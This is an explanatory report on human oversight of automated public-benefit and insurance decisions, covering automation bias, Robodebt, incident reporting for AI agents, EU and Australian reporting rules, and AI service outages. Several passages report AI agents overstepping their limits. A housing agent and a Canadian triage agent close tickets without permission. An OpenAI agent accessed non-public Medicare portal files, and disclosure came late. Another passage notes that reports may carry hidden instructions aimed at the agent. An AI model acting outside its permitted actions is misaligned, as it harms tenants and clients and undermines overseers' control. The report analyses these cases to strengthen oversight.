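In KFF's figures, the share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS. Patients' temperament is unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap. Kaiser runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle more disagreements before a formal denial, or may be less inclined to contest one. KFF counts appeals by insurer, not by patient, so its figures cannot show whether the people who did not appeal were sicker, older or poorer.

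*Rethinking the Loop* describes what stops people from contesting decisions about public benefits. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) wrote it for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US digital rights organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. Notices are often vague or contradictory. Getting one explained can take several trips to an office or hours on the phone, and the person may then face a formal hearing without a lawyer. Many never learn that an AI system had any part in the decision.

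These obstacles are probably hardest on the people with the most to lose. Someone recovering from a stroke in a nursing home, for example, would struggle to spend a morning on hold. In the inspector general's review, insurers and their contractors denied skilled nursing care to 40 per cent of nursing home residents who requested it, compared with 11 per cent of other people who requested it.

Patients have one advantage over the refused tenant, because a hospital that wants to discharge someone has staff who know how to appeal and a financial reason to do it. When the tenant gives up, only the tenant loses money. The 10 per cent in the invented example may therefore be too optimistic for a rent rebate. An agency could find out only by rechecking a random sample of uncontested refusals.

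### Automation bias

Review also depends on the reviewer noticing the error, which automation bias can prevent. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) uses the term only where an operator overlooks or ignores evidence that the system is failing. An officer may be sensible to follow an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time. But she shows automation bias if she approves the refusal with the insurer's letter open on her screen and the words "one-off settlement" in it.

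The problem tends to get worse as the system improves. If the agent is wrong in one refusal out of 20, an officer who checks 300 a day sees about 15 errors and has a reason to stay alert. If the agent improves to one error in 600, she sees about one every two days. By then she will have approved hundreds of correct refusals in a row, and the wrong one will look like the rest. Zerilli and colleagues report that experts are as prone to this as novices, even after rigorous training.

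Zerilli and colleagues examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found surprisingly little about automation bias. Much of what researchers know about it comes from other fields, and a caseworker processing rebate files is in a different position from a pilot monitoring an autopilot.

### What experiments show about reviewers

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban draw on several controlled experiments. In one, by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) found that people often followed bad algorithmic advice even when they had evidence that it was wrong.

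Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2022) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. Reviewers may therefore over-rely on advice in general, in which case a human recommendation would mislead them just as easily. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person being judged, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a national scandal over discriminatory benefit checks had just made them more careful.

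Explanations don't reliably help reviewers find mistakes. A reviewer needs to know how the agent reached $3,100 a month, but a fluent explanation can persuade her that the figure is right when it isn't. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that unnecessary explanations can be useless or harmful. Zerilli and colleagues describe an alternative called cognitive forcing, in which the software's design makes people pay attention. The housing agency's software could require the officer to enter her own income figure from the bank statements before it shows her the agent's. This design also follows from the finding about simulated defendants. But people tend to dislike software that makes them work harder, and a busy officer will look for a way round it.

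In simulated trials, warning judges that a risk-assessment tool was not very accurate seemed to reduce their reliance on it. Making people answerable for their decisions also appears to make them more selective about the advice they follow.

The evidence that time pressure makes reviews worse is weaker than one might expect from how often people blame it. Ninety-six seconds per file is plausibly too little. In UnitedHealthcare's own tests, a machine-assisted process cut the average review by six to ten minutes, but the reviews were not necessarily worse, since the software may only have saved the nurse from searching through a file. To find out, someone would have to give reviewers the same wrong recommendations under different time limits and count how many they caught.

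The housing agency could run that test itself. It could place 50 refusals it knows to be wrong among an officer's ordinary files, without issuing them. If she catches 30, her detection rate is 60 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points. The agency could repeat the test with a different set of files and a lighter workload. The results would be more useful than a rate taken from an experiment about defendants, because most of these experiments tested a single recommendation, while the officer has to find the one bad step among the many an agent took.

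### Giving reviewers a real chance

*Rethinking the Loop* gives detailed advice on human oversight of benefits decisions. It acknowledges that research doesn't yet show what training reviewers need, so much of the advice rests on judgement and on its authors' experience of challenging these systems.

They recommend that agencies:

- add reviewers and review time as the number of automated decisions grows
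- stop rewarding staff for speed
- write down whether a reviewer can replace a decision entirely or only adjust it within a margin
- show reviewers the original information next to the AI system's interpretation of it
- tell staff about known faults and how accurate the system is for different groups
- record when, why and for whom staff change a decision.

The record of changes matters because an agency can learn from a trend even when it can't interpret the rate itself. If officers usually overrule 6 per cent of refusals and the figure suddenly falls to 1 per cent, someone should find out why. The agent may have improved, or officers may be reviewing refusals less carefully because a new manager has started publishing how many files each of them closes.

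In the most demanding proposal, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that an agency consider presuming that applicants qualify if it can't supply enough oversight to decide on time. Suppose 100 applications for a rebate of $250 a month are delayed by a month, and 80 of the applicants qualify. Paying everyone for that month would give $5,000 to people who don't qualify, while paying no one would withhold $20,000 from people who do, at least until the agency catches up. The presumption looks sensible on these numbers, but would look much worse for a programme where most applicants don't qualify or where the agency can't recover the money.

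Their advice would also reduce the savings that made the agent attractive. They acknowledge this, and tell agencies to count the cost of oversight before adopting a system.

### Robodebt

Even good reviewers may leave the cause of an error unfixed, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Robodebt used a simple automated rule, not modern AI. It averaged a person's annual income across every fortnight and used the result to calculate how much welfare they supposedly had to repay. But entitlement depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

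A hypothetical student received benefits for six months while earning nothing, then earned $26,000 in a six-month job. The rule averages her income over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits. This produces a debt that she doesn't owe. To disprove it, she has to find payslips that may be years old.

Some people challenged these debts and won. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings, so they did not lead to a court judgment that would have bound it in other cases. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same problem could not cite them. The scheme kept issuing debts even though independent human reviewers had correctly rejected its method. Courts eventually found the scheme illegal, and the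 government compensated many of the victims, as Zerilli and colleagues recount.

In terms of the opening calculation, Robodebt's reviewers could have corrected 100 per cent of the cases they saw without making much difference. There was no way to bring their reversals to the people who controlled the rule and oblige them to act. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban make a similar point with the example of a system that regularly underestimates the home care that people with cerebral palsy need. They argue that someone with greater authority should change the system so that frontline staff don't have to correct it person by person.

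### The argument for a human reviewer

Robodebt shows that a human reviewer isn't enough, which leaves open whether one is necessary. The legal rights to human intervention described earlier assume so. The argument behind them can be set out as follows:

1. Some decisions need discretion, because the rules did not foresee the facts.
2. Someone must be answerable for the outcome.
3. The affected person should be heard by someone who can take in what she says.
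4. The review must be independent of whatever caused the first error.
5. Only a human reviewer can meet all four needs.
6. Therefore, the reviewer must be human.

Premises 1 to 4 are hard to reject outright, at least for serious decisions. Nearly all the disagreement is about premise 5, and it differs for each need.

The case for a human reviewer is strongest when a decision involves discretion. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that AI systems are often poor at judging whether a person "needs" a service or "intends" to deceive, because they work from limited information and don't adapt to situations outside their model. In the UK, an official given discretion by statute must exercise it herself and can't blindly apply a policy, so Zerilli and colleagues think uncritical reliance on an algorithm is probably unlawful. But many decisions, such as recognizing that an insurance payout is not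 a wage, involve no discretion.

A person must be accountable for each decision, but that person need not be the reviewer. The head of the housing agency could answer for every decision, including those a machine reviewed, just as she answers for letters she never reads. Defenders of human review can reply that this responsibility is too remote to change anything, because someone responsible for 100,000 refusals can only look at averages. An official whose name is on a single refusal has a reason to check it.

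Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on research in which people were more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when authorities treated them with respect and gave them reasons they could understand. He concludes that a system can perform well and still lack legitimacy, meaning that the people subject to it do not recognise its power as rightful. He calls for accessible ways to challenge decisions, impartial review and effective redress.

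This is a strong argument for a proper appeal, but it doesn't quite establish premise 5. Whether people feel heard by a machine is an empirical question, and the answer may change as they get used to such systems. People may also accept a decision that is wrong. A tenant may be more satisfied when a kind officer listens for half an hour and then upholds a wrong refusal than when a curt letter restores her rebate, even though the refusal leaves her $250 a month worse off.

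Premise 5 is weakest on independence. A human officer who starts from the agent's summary is not independent of its mistake, while a separate system that reads only the original documents might be. But two AI models may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data. Suppose a second model would catch 80 per cent of the first one's 5,000 errors if their mistakes were unrelated, but it shares 2,000 of them. It then catches 80 per cent of the remaining 3,000, or 2,400, which is less than half of all the errors. Human reviewers can also share an error when they work from the same faulty manual.

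### The case against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the best-known argument against the conclusion in "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020). He considers four justifications for such a right: that people decide more accurately overall, that individuals have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and that machine decisions harm people outside the case. He finds that none of them justifies a general right. He argues that, in most cases, a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, enforceable in court and addressing due process, privacy and discrimination, would protect people better.

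Huq's argument is strong largely because it compares machines with real officials instead of ideal ones. Human reviewers are inconsistent, tired and sometimes prejudiced. It would be odd to give the tenant a right to a worse decision because a person made it. His proposal suits predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, because an agency can check thousands of them against what happened. It helps less with a single mistake, because a system can be well calibrated across 100,000 people and still count one tenant's burglary payout as income. She needs someone to correct her case.

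Zerilli and colleagues argue that when a machine clearly outperforms people at a task, people should be effectively barred from interfering with its outputs, because interference can make the results worse. They favour passing work back and forth between people and machines when the two are about equally good.

Suppose the reviewers in the invented example still correct 80 per cent of the wrong decisions they see, but also wrongly overturn 5 per cent of the correct ones. If they review all 100,000 decisions, they fix 4,000 errors and create 4,750, so the total rises from 5,000 to 5,750. If they review only the 2,400 contested decisions, they fix 400 errors and create 95, so the total falls to 4,695. Reviewing only contested decisions helps because about 21 per cent of them are wrong, compared with 5 per cent of all decisions. Human appeals can therefore reduce errors even when a system is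 good enough that having officers review every decision would add to them.

Counting errors this way gives them all equal weight, which defenders of human review would dispute. Wrongly granting a rebate costs the agency $250 a month, but a family wrongly refused one could lose its home. If most of the reviewers' new mistakes are rebates granted wrongly, the extra errors may be worth accepting.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is optimistic about machines for a different reason. He argues that government has become too complex for courts and the public to check, and that AI could help them by searching huge records and exposing hidden assumptions. Under his proposal, agencies would keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests and versions, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. More speculatively, he suggests that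 better technical methods may one day let overseers verify an agency's reasoning directly.

Deference to an audit is risky for the tenant. An audit may show that the agent gets 99 per cent of rebates right, and the agency could then cite it against people in the other 1 per cent, even though appeals exist for cases that differ from the average. Caputo's proposal is more convincing as a way to catch a fault like Robodebt's, where the rule itself was wrong and an audit of it would have covered everyone at once.

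### Mixed designs

Besides reviewing decisions itself, AI can bring more cases to human reviewers. For example, a tool could read a refusal letter, compare it with the person's documents and draft an appeal. This would address the largest loss in the opening calculation, the 4,500 people with a wrong decision who never contest it.

Suppose such a tool doubles the share of wronged people who contest, from 10 to 20 per cent. Appeals would also become easier for people whose decisions were correct, so suppose the share of them who contest rises from 2 to 6 per cent. Reviewers would then face 6,700 cases instead of 2,400. If they still catch 80 per cent of the errors, they correct 800, twice as many as before, although the overturn rate falls to 12 per cent. If the agency hires nobody and the rushed reviewers catch only 40 per cent, they correct 400, the same number as before the tool. The tool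 helps only if the agency pays for more reviewers or lets people fix simple errors without a full appeal.

Another option is to have a second system reread every decision and send doubtful ones to a person, whether or not anyone complains. Suppose it flags 10,000 decisions, including 3,000 of the 5,000 wrong ones, and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those 3,000. That corrects 2,400 errors, or 48 per cent, compared with 8 per cent from appeals alone. It requires 10,000 reviews, but it reaches people who can't write a letter or don't know that anything is wrong. UnitedHealthcare's working group discussed essentially the same technology, but for identifying the patients most likely to object rather than the denials most likely to be mistaken.

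Supporters of human review would worry that the screen will end up deciding who gets a serious hearing. It missed wrong decisions about 2,000 people, and reviewers might take those people less seriously because a machine has already cleared their files. They should therefore keep their right to ask for a person, and the reviewer shouldn't see the screening result before reaching a view. Supporters of machine review would reply that every such protection costs money that could have gone into a better screen. That may be right for small sums and simple rules, but someone facing eviction shouldn't have to depend on the screen.

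An agency could also let software correct a decision in the person's favour but require a human to confirm any refusal. The tenant would get her rebate back the same day, and if the software left the refusal in place, she could still argue her case to a person. But if software has already approved every easy application, the rest look suspicious to the officer who reviews them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations even when insurers use it only to approve requests. To resist that pressure, an officer needs to know how often the remaining applications turn out to be valid, and the agency can tell the officer only if it keeps checking a sample of them.

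## What should happen after someone reports unexpected behaviour?

Appeals and sample checks find wrong decisions, but an agent can also go wrong without making a decision, as it did when repair requests disappeared from the housing officer's list too early.

People who complain want the agency to put their own case right, so it needs to know who they are and which decision they mean. Someone who reports unexpected behaviour is only saying that something looks wrong. That person might be a plumber who arrives at a flat to find his job cancelled, or a neighbour who has no account with the agency. Neither should have to log in, prove a loss or show that an AI system was responsible. Outsiders often can't tell whether AI was involved. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists a 2025 phishing campaign that impersonated Australian government services as only "purportedly" enhanced by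 AI. A form that opens with the compulsory question "Did our AI agent do this?" would turn the plumber away, even though staff could answer it from the agent's logs.

### From the report to the pause

Suppose the officer sends her report at 10:05. The agent has closed three repair requests since nine o'clock, although no plumber has visited any of the flats. The reporting system saves her words, the time and the three request numbers, and gives the report a case number. Within minutes she gets an acknowledgement that names the person handling her case.

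The agent must not be able to change or close the reports. If they arrive as tickets in the system it manages, it may close them along with tickets about leaks. It also shouldn't sort reports about itself, partly because a stranger's message can contain hidden instructions. The Government of Canada tells departments to treat outside text as data to analyse, not as instructions to follow.

The person who handles the report then asks how much harm the behaviour could do if it continued and whether staff could undo it.

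| Report | Possible harm | Can staff undo it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the wrong office hours | Low | Yes | Correct the answer the same day |
| The agent books two plumbers for one job | Low | Yes | Cancel one and look for a pattern |
| The agent closes repair requests that nobody has dealt with | High if one is a leak | The closure, but not the water damage | Stop closures at once, then investigate |
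| The agent sends one tenant's letter to another | High | No | Stop outgoing letters and check privacy-breach duties |

The rating should not depend on what the reporter has lost. An officer who spots a wrong closure while the plumber is still on his way has prevented the damage, but the fault is as serious as if the ceiling had come down. The National AI Centre calls it good practice to report such near-misses and how the organisation corrected them.

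### Who can pause an agent without proof?

Waiting for proof is expensive when a fault does harm quickly. Suppose pausing the agent's repair work for two hours costs the agency $600, because staff have to take requests by telephone, while letting a faulty agent run for those two hours causes $6,000 of damage on average. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 10 per cent, and three unexplained closures in an hour probably put it well above that. If the agency had no telephone desk and a pause cost $3,000 in missed repairs, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. A manager who insists on proof sets the threshold close to 100 per cent in both cases.

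Someone on every shift therefore needs the authority to pause the agent if they suspect a problem. The Government of Canada wants each agent to have a named accountable role, with a delegate for absences, and a clear way to pause the agent when nobody knows who owns it. The housing agency could go further and let any housing officer stop repair closures for two hours, after which a manager must extend or lift the pause. Restarting the agent should take more authority than pausing it, because whoever restarts it is vouching that it is safe.

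The agency also has to accept false alarms. At a threshold of 10 per cent, nine out of ten pauses could be unnecessary without the policy doing more harm than good. If a manager reprimands an officer for an unnecessary pause, the next officer will wait until she is certain before pausing the agent. A manager who gets too many false alarms would do better to show officers the agent's reason for each closure, so that they can rule out harmless closures themselves.

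### Finding the other cases and fixing the fault

The officer reported three closures because those were the ones she happened to see. Staff now have to find every request the agent has closed without a completed visit since the last date they know it worked properly. Whether they can do so depends on what someone decided months earlier to log. The Government of Canada recommends recording which tool an agent used, when, with what result and with what type of input, but recording the actual values only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires it. This protects privacy, but staff can't work out which tenant to ring from a log that records only that the agent closed "a request". The agency should therefore decide in advance that request numbers are among the values it needs to record for these purposes.

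The developer needs to know when the behaviour occurred, which software version was running, and what the agency has already switched off, and it needs a few examples with personal details removed. The National AI Centre recommends two-way communication between developers and deployers about incidents, and contracts that specify what information they share and when they update it. The housing agency also benefits from hearing back from the developer, since another landlord may have already reported the same fault.

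The agency should save the logs and settings of the faulty version before the developer changes anything, because a quick repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Staff can then test the repaired agent on the requests it mishandled and approve each closure themselves for the first week.

The last step is to reply to the person who made the report. The agency might tell the officer on Thursday that the agent wrongly closed 34 requests because it was matching jobs by building instead of by flat, and that all of them are open again. The agency can give the plumber the same answer without the addresses. If the agent behaved correctly, the agency should explain why, because people who hear nothing have little reason to report the next fault.

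### False, malicious and missing reports

Most false reports are likely to be honest mistakes. A tenant may report that the agent lost her request because she doesn't know that a plumber finished the job while she was at work. Staff can explain what happened and close the report.

A malicious report might come from a contractor who wants a rival's bookings frozen, or from someone who enjoys shutting things down. The agency can protect itself by treating a public report as a reason to investigate and letting staff decide whether to pause the agent. Staff can check a report by ringing three tenants, which takes a few minutes. If the harm could happen before they finish checking, they can restrict the one function the report describes and leave the rest running. The number of messages should count for little, since 200 identical emails may come from one person with a script. Anonymous reports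 can be as useful as signed ones when the logs support them. Only people who knowingly make false reports should face any penalty.

Failure to report may be the larger problem. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind that for ordinary software. They proposed a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared way to pass on flaws that affect several developers' models. Legal protection matters most to outsiders, who may fear a lawsuit if they test a company's system without permission. Borrowing from software security has limits, though, because a security researcher can usually reproduce a flaw, but a tenant who saw an agent behave oddly once may never see it again.

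Kevin Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 entries in the AI Incident Database in 2024 and concluded that some uncertainty about what happened is unavoidable. That is a good reason for a reporting form to accept "I don't know" as an answer. Neither paper measured whether a reporting system reduces harm. The number of entries in a public database can't show this either, because it can rise when agents fail more often or when more people report failures.

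### Canada's ticket-closing agent

Software can sometimes detect a fault before any person does. The Government of Canada's guide gives the example of a triage agent that drafts replies to clients and routes their cases. Its designers meant it only to draft. During a surge in demand, it starts triggering ticket closures, and some clients get incomplete service. This happens because some reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a ticket as resolved unless someone has explicitly prevented it.

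The guide then describes a team that prepared for this. The team runs the agent in a draft-only mode, where it can take only a short list of allowed actions and can't send final replies or change a ticket's status. If the agent attempts anything like a closure, or sets off the workflow that closes tickets, it pauses automatically and the team gets an alert. Employees also have a one-click stop button and a reopening step that they tested before launch. When the surge comes, the safeguards catch the closures, the activity log shows what the agent did, and employees reopen the affected cases.

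The agent in this example closed tickets without permission to do so. Permissions limit the commands an agent can give, but here the ticketing system closed the tickets as a side effect of a permitted action. An alarm set to detect only a "close" command would not have gone off. A more reliable alarm goes off when a ticket changes to "resolved" without an employee's name on the change.

Early detection also reduces the work left to do. If the agent wrongly closes five tickets a minute, pausing it after the first closure leaves one ticket to reopen, while finding out two hours later from angry telephone calls leaves the team with 600.

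When employees reopen wrongly closed tickets, they have to leave alone the ones that colleagues closed for good reason. Each reopened ticket should keep its original date, so that the client doesn't go to the back of the queue for a mistake that wasn't hers. Anyone who received a closure message needs another saying that the case is still open.

The automatic pause also has a drawback, because it removes the agent during a surge, when the team needs it most. A team could instead let the agent keep writing drafts into a separate folder not connected to the ticketing system. A full pause also affects tasks already under way, which is a separate problem. The Government of Canada wrote the example to illustrate good practice and gives no detection time or number of cases, so the example doesn't show how often such pauses work.

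### Who has to pass a report on?

Under Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act, if the deployer of a high-risk system has reason to consider that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, the deployer must suspend use. It must also inform the provider (the Act's word for the developer) or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay. "Reason to consider" requires much less than proof. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

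Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to promptly report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025). The deadline ranges from two to fifteen days depending on the severity and type of incident, according to another law firm, Jones Walker (2025). Providers ordinarily have fifteen days after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

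Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. One miscounted insurance payout would probably not qualify, but a pattern of refusals that discriminated against disabled tenants might. The part of the housing agent that handles repairs is unlikely to be high-risk, so if a ceiling were ruined, these articles might not require the agency to tell anyone, and any such duty would have to come from its contract with the developer.

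When the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, it gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The AI Omnibus has since moved the deployer's duty in Article 26 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess benefits. Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, so its start date is unsettled, like that of Article 86. Organisations can already use the template voluntarily, and the Commission meant the draft guidance to help deployers as well as providers, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

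California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report a "critical safety incident". Developers of the most capable models must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers events such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone, so the housing officer could not use the channel to report disappearing repair requests.

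### The Medicare portal notification

On 18 June 2026 US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending accessed non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November.

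| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent accesses the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
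| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI held the information for at least 29 days before it sent the email. On 13 August, it could have told Services Australia in two sentences that a model had reached non-public files in June and that it was still checking. That would have been enough for the agency to act on, although OpenAI could say that it was searching billions of test and training runs and wanted to be sure of its facts. Even if the agency had moved no faster than it did in September, it would have taken the portal offline about four weeks earlier. Until the portal went offline, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

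Services Australia also lost time, though far less. OpenAI emailed an inbox that the agency keeps for security tips from the public. Staff check the inbox daily, but they did not find the email until almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend that followed, the agency confirmed the weakness. It then took the portal offline as a precaution, five and a half days after the email arrived.

Taking a statistics portal offline for a few days mostly inconveniences researchers, so by the reasoning about repair closures the agency needed only modest suspicion to do it. There was a case for checking first, since a hoax could also begin with an unexpected message from someone claiming to be OpenAI. The agency could also have tested the message by ringing OpenAI, which had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate contacted the company's Australian team on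 16 September, the day after the portal went down.

The tabled messages show how easily a report can fail to reach people who need it. Services Australia had rated the incident as low in impact. On 19 September, a member of the minister's staff asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. Its security chief, Garrett McDonald, replied that it had not, because it had first focused on verification and mitigation. If the agency had listed whom to tell before any incident, the staff member would not have had to ask. On 18 September, McDonald had written that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Secrecy is sensible while a weakness remains open to attack, but the portal had by then been offline for three days.

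Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public about two weeks after the email. He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

OpenAI had meanwhile announced a voluntary procedure for such cases on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for cases ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that these particularly include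 cases involving third parties, so the Medicare incident would probably have been one. An open-ended schedule is defensible for a public report because it has to be accurate, but the organisation whose files the agent opened needs a private warning long before the report is published.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and largely conceded the point, saying the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, send regular updates, review its agents' tests back to November 2025 and support mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the inquiry that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or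 sooner". Such a promise is easy to make about a competitor's incident, but it suggests that the industry would find a deadline of days workable.

Australia has no such deadline yet. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes that wording, but its headline says that Australia will require such reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports more precisely that the recommendations set no reporting rule and no start date.

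The government also plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people capable of investigating serious incidents would come from. The legislation will also have to define when the reporting period starts. If it starts when a company discovers an incident, it would not have covered the 54 days before OpenAI's team documented this one, and a company that never searched its logs would never miss the deadline. The legislation therefore needs to combine a reporting deadline with a duty to monitor.

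## Why do AI agents become unavailable, and how often?

The housing agency may pause its own agent after a report of odd behaviour, but the agent can also stop because of a fault or decision outside the agency. The developer's model often runs in other companies' data centres, and a government can order the developer to withdraw it. The causes differ mainly in who stops the agent and how much warning the deployer gets.

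| Cause | Who stops the agent | Warning for the deployer | When the agent returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Nobody on purpose | None | Unknown, usually within hours |
| Deployer's own pause | The deployer | As much as it allows itself | When the deployer decides |
| Developer's safety pause | The developer | Possibly none | When the developer decides |
| Model retirement | The developer | Usually weeks or months | Never with the same model |
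| Government order | The developer, under legal compulsion | Possibly none | Unknown |

A provider can also cut off one customer while everyone else's agents keep working, as Belo found when it lost its Claude accounts.

### How often do AI services fail?

Ookla, which measures internet performance, counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median daily number of reports from US users on Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

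As nocode.tech points out, Ookla's count measures how many people complained, which depends on how many people use the service. It does not measure uptime, the share of time a service works, so its figure of 39 days out of the quarter's 90 does not show that Claude broke down on each of those days.

Claude's figure is especially hard to interpret because Ookla took the median over the period from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about two-fifths of the way through, which lowered its median. Suppose the median was 40 reports a day, and Claude later became so popular that an ordinary day brought 300 complaints about passwords and slow connections. A small fault that added 150 more would then be enough for the day to count as a disruption day. ChatGPT already had a large audience in early 2025, so it needed a much bigger failure to pass its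 own threshold.

User reports also miss many failures that matter to a deployer. Tenants are unlikely to complain to Downdetector if the housing agent stops at three in the morning, but a 20-minute chatbot login fault at lunchtime could bring thousands of complaints.

In early September 2026, OpenAI reported 99.64 per cent uptime for ChatGPT over the previous 90 days (about 8 hours of downtime) and Anthropic reported 99.4 per cent for its Claude website (about 13 hours), according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. A company's own agent usually reaches a model through an API, a connection for software. API uptime was 99.94 per cent for OpenAI (about 1.3 hours of downtime) and 99.5 per cent for Anthropic (about 11 hours). Both companies average over all their models and customers, so a deployer that depends on a less reliable model may have had much more downtime.

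Adding up the incidents that providers log gives a very different answer, but it overstates downtime because incidents can overlap and many affect only one model or a minority of requests. Nuno Tomas, founder of the monitoring company IsDown, counted 55 Anthropic incidents in February 2026, with an average resolution time of 307 minutes. Together they come to about 280 hours, or two-fifths of the month, though Claude was plainly not out of service for that long. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes a July incident that lasted three hours and 45 minutes, in which only some users saw errors, mostly in the first hour.

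Long tasks are more likely than short questions to be interrupted by an outage. If a service has four outages of 2.7 hours each in 90 days, its uptime is 99.5 per cent. A question that takes a few seconds then has a 0.5 per cent chance of meeting an outage, but a three-hour task has a chance of about 1 per cent, because an outage can also begin while the task is running.

### Three providers on one morning

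On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within hours of each other. Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

| Service | Disruption (UTC) | Cause the company gave | Peak US user reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | "Infrastructure issue" | About 1,400 |
| Grok | 13:30 to about 17:00 | Outage at a data centre in Memphis | About 1,200 |
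| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:58 to 16:55 | Routing error | More than 35,000 |

The times for Claude and ChatGPT come from the providers' status updates, which the monitoring company Pulsetic copied in *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Grok's come from a status page cited in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). By these times, the three disruptions overlapped for 78 minutes. ChatGPT had the shortest disruption but about 25 times as many complaints as Claude, which again shows that complaints are a poor measure of downtime.

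Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a narrower window for the routing error itself, from about 14:43 to 15:17. The status page later recorded more errors. After the incident ended, some people who controlled Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from a phone had to pair the phone again.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage. Anthropic, which rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI, may have been one of them. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* mentions another theory, that people who lost access to Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT in large numbers. Both theories fit the order of events, but OpenAI's routing error could have been a coincidence.

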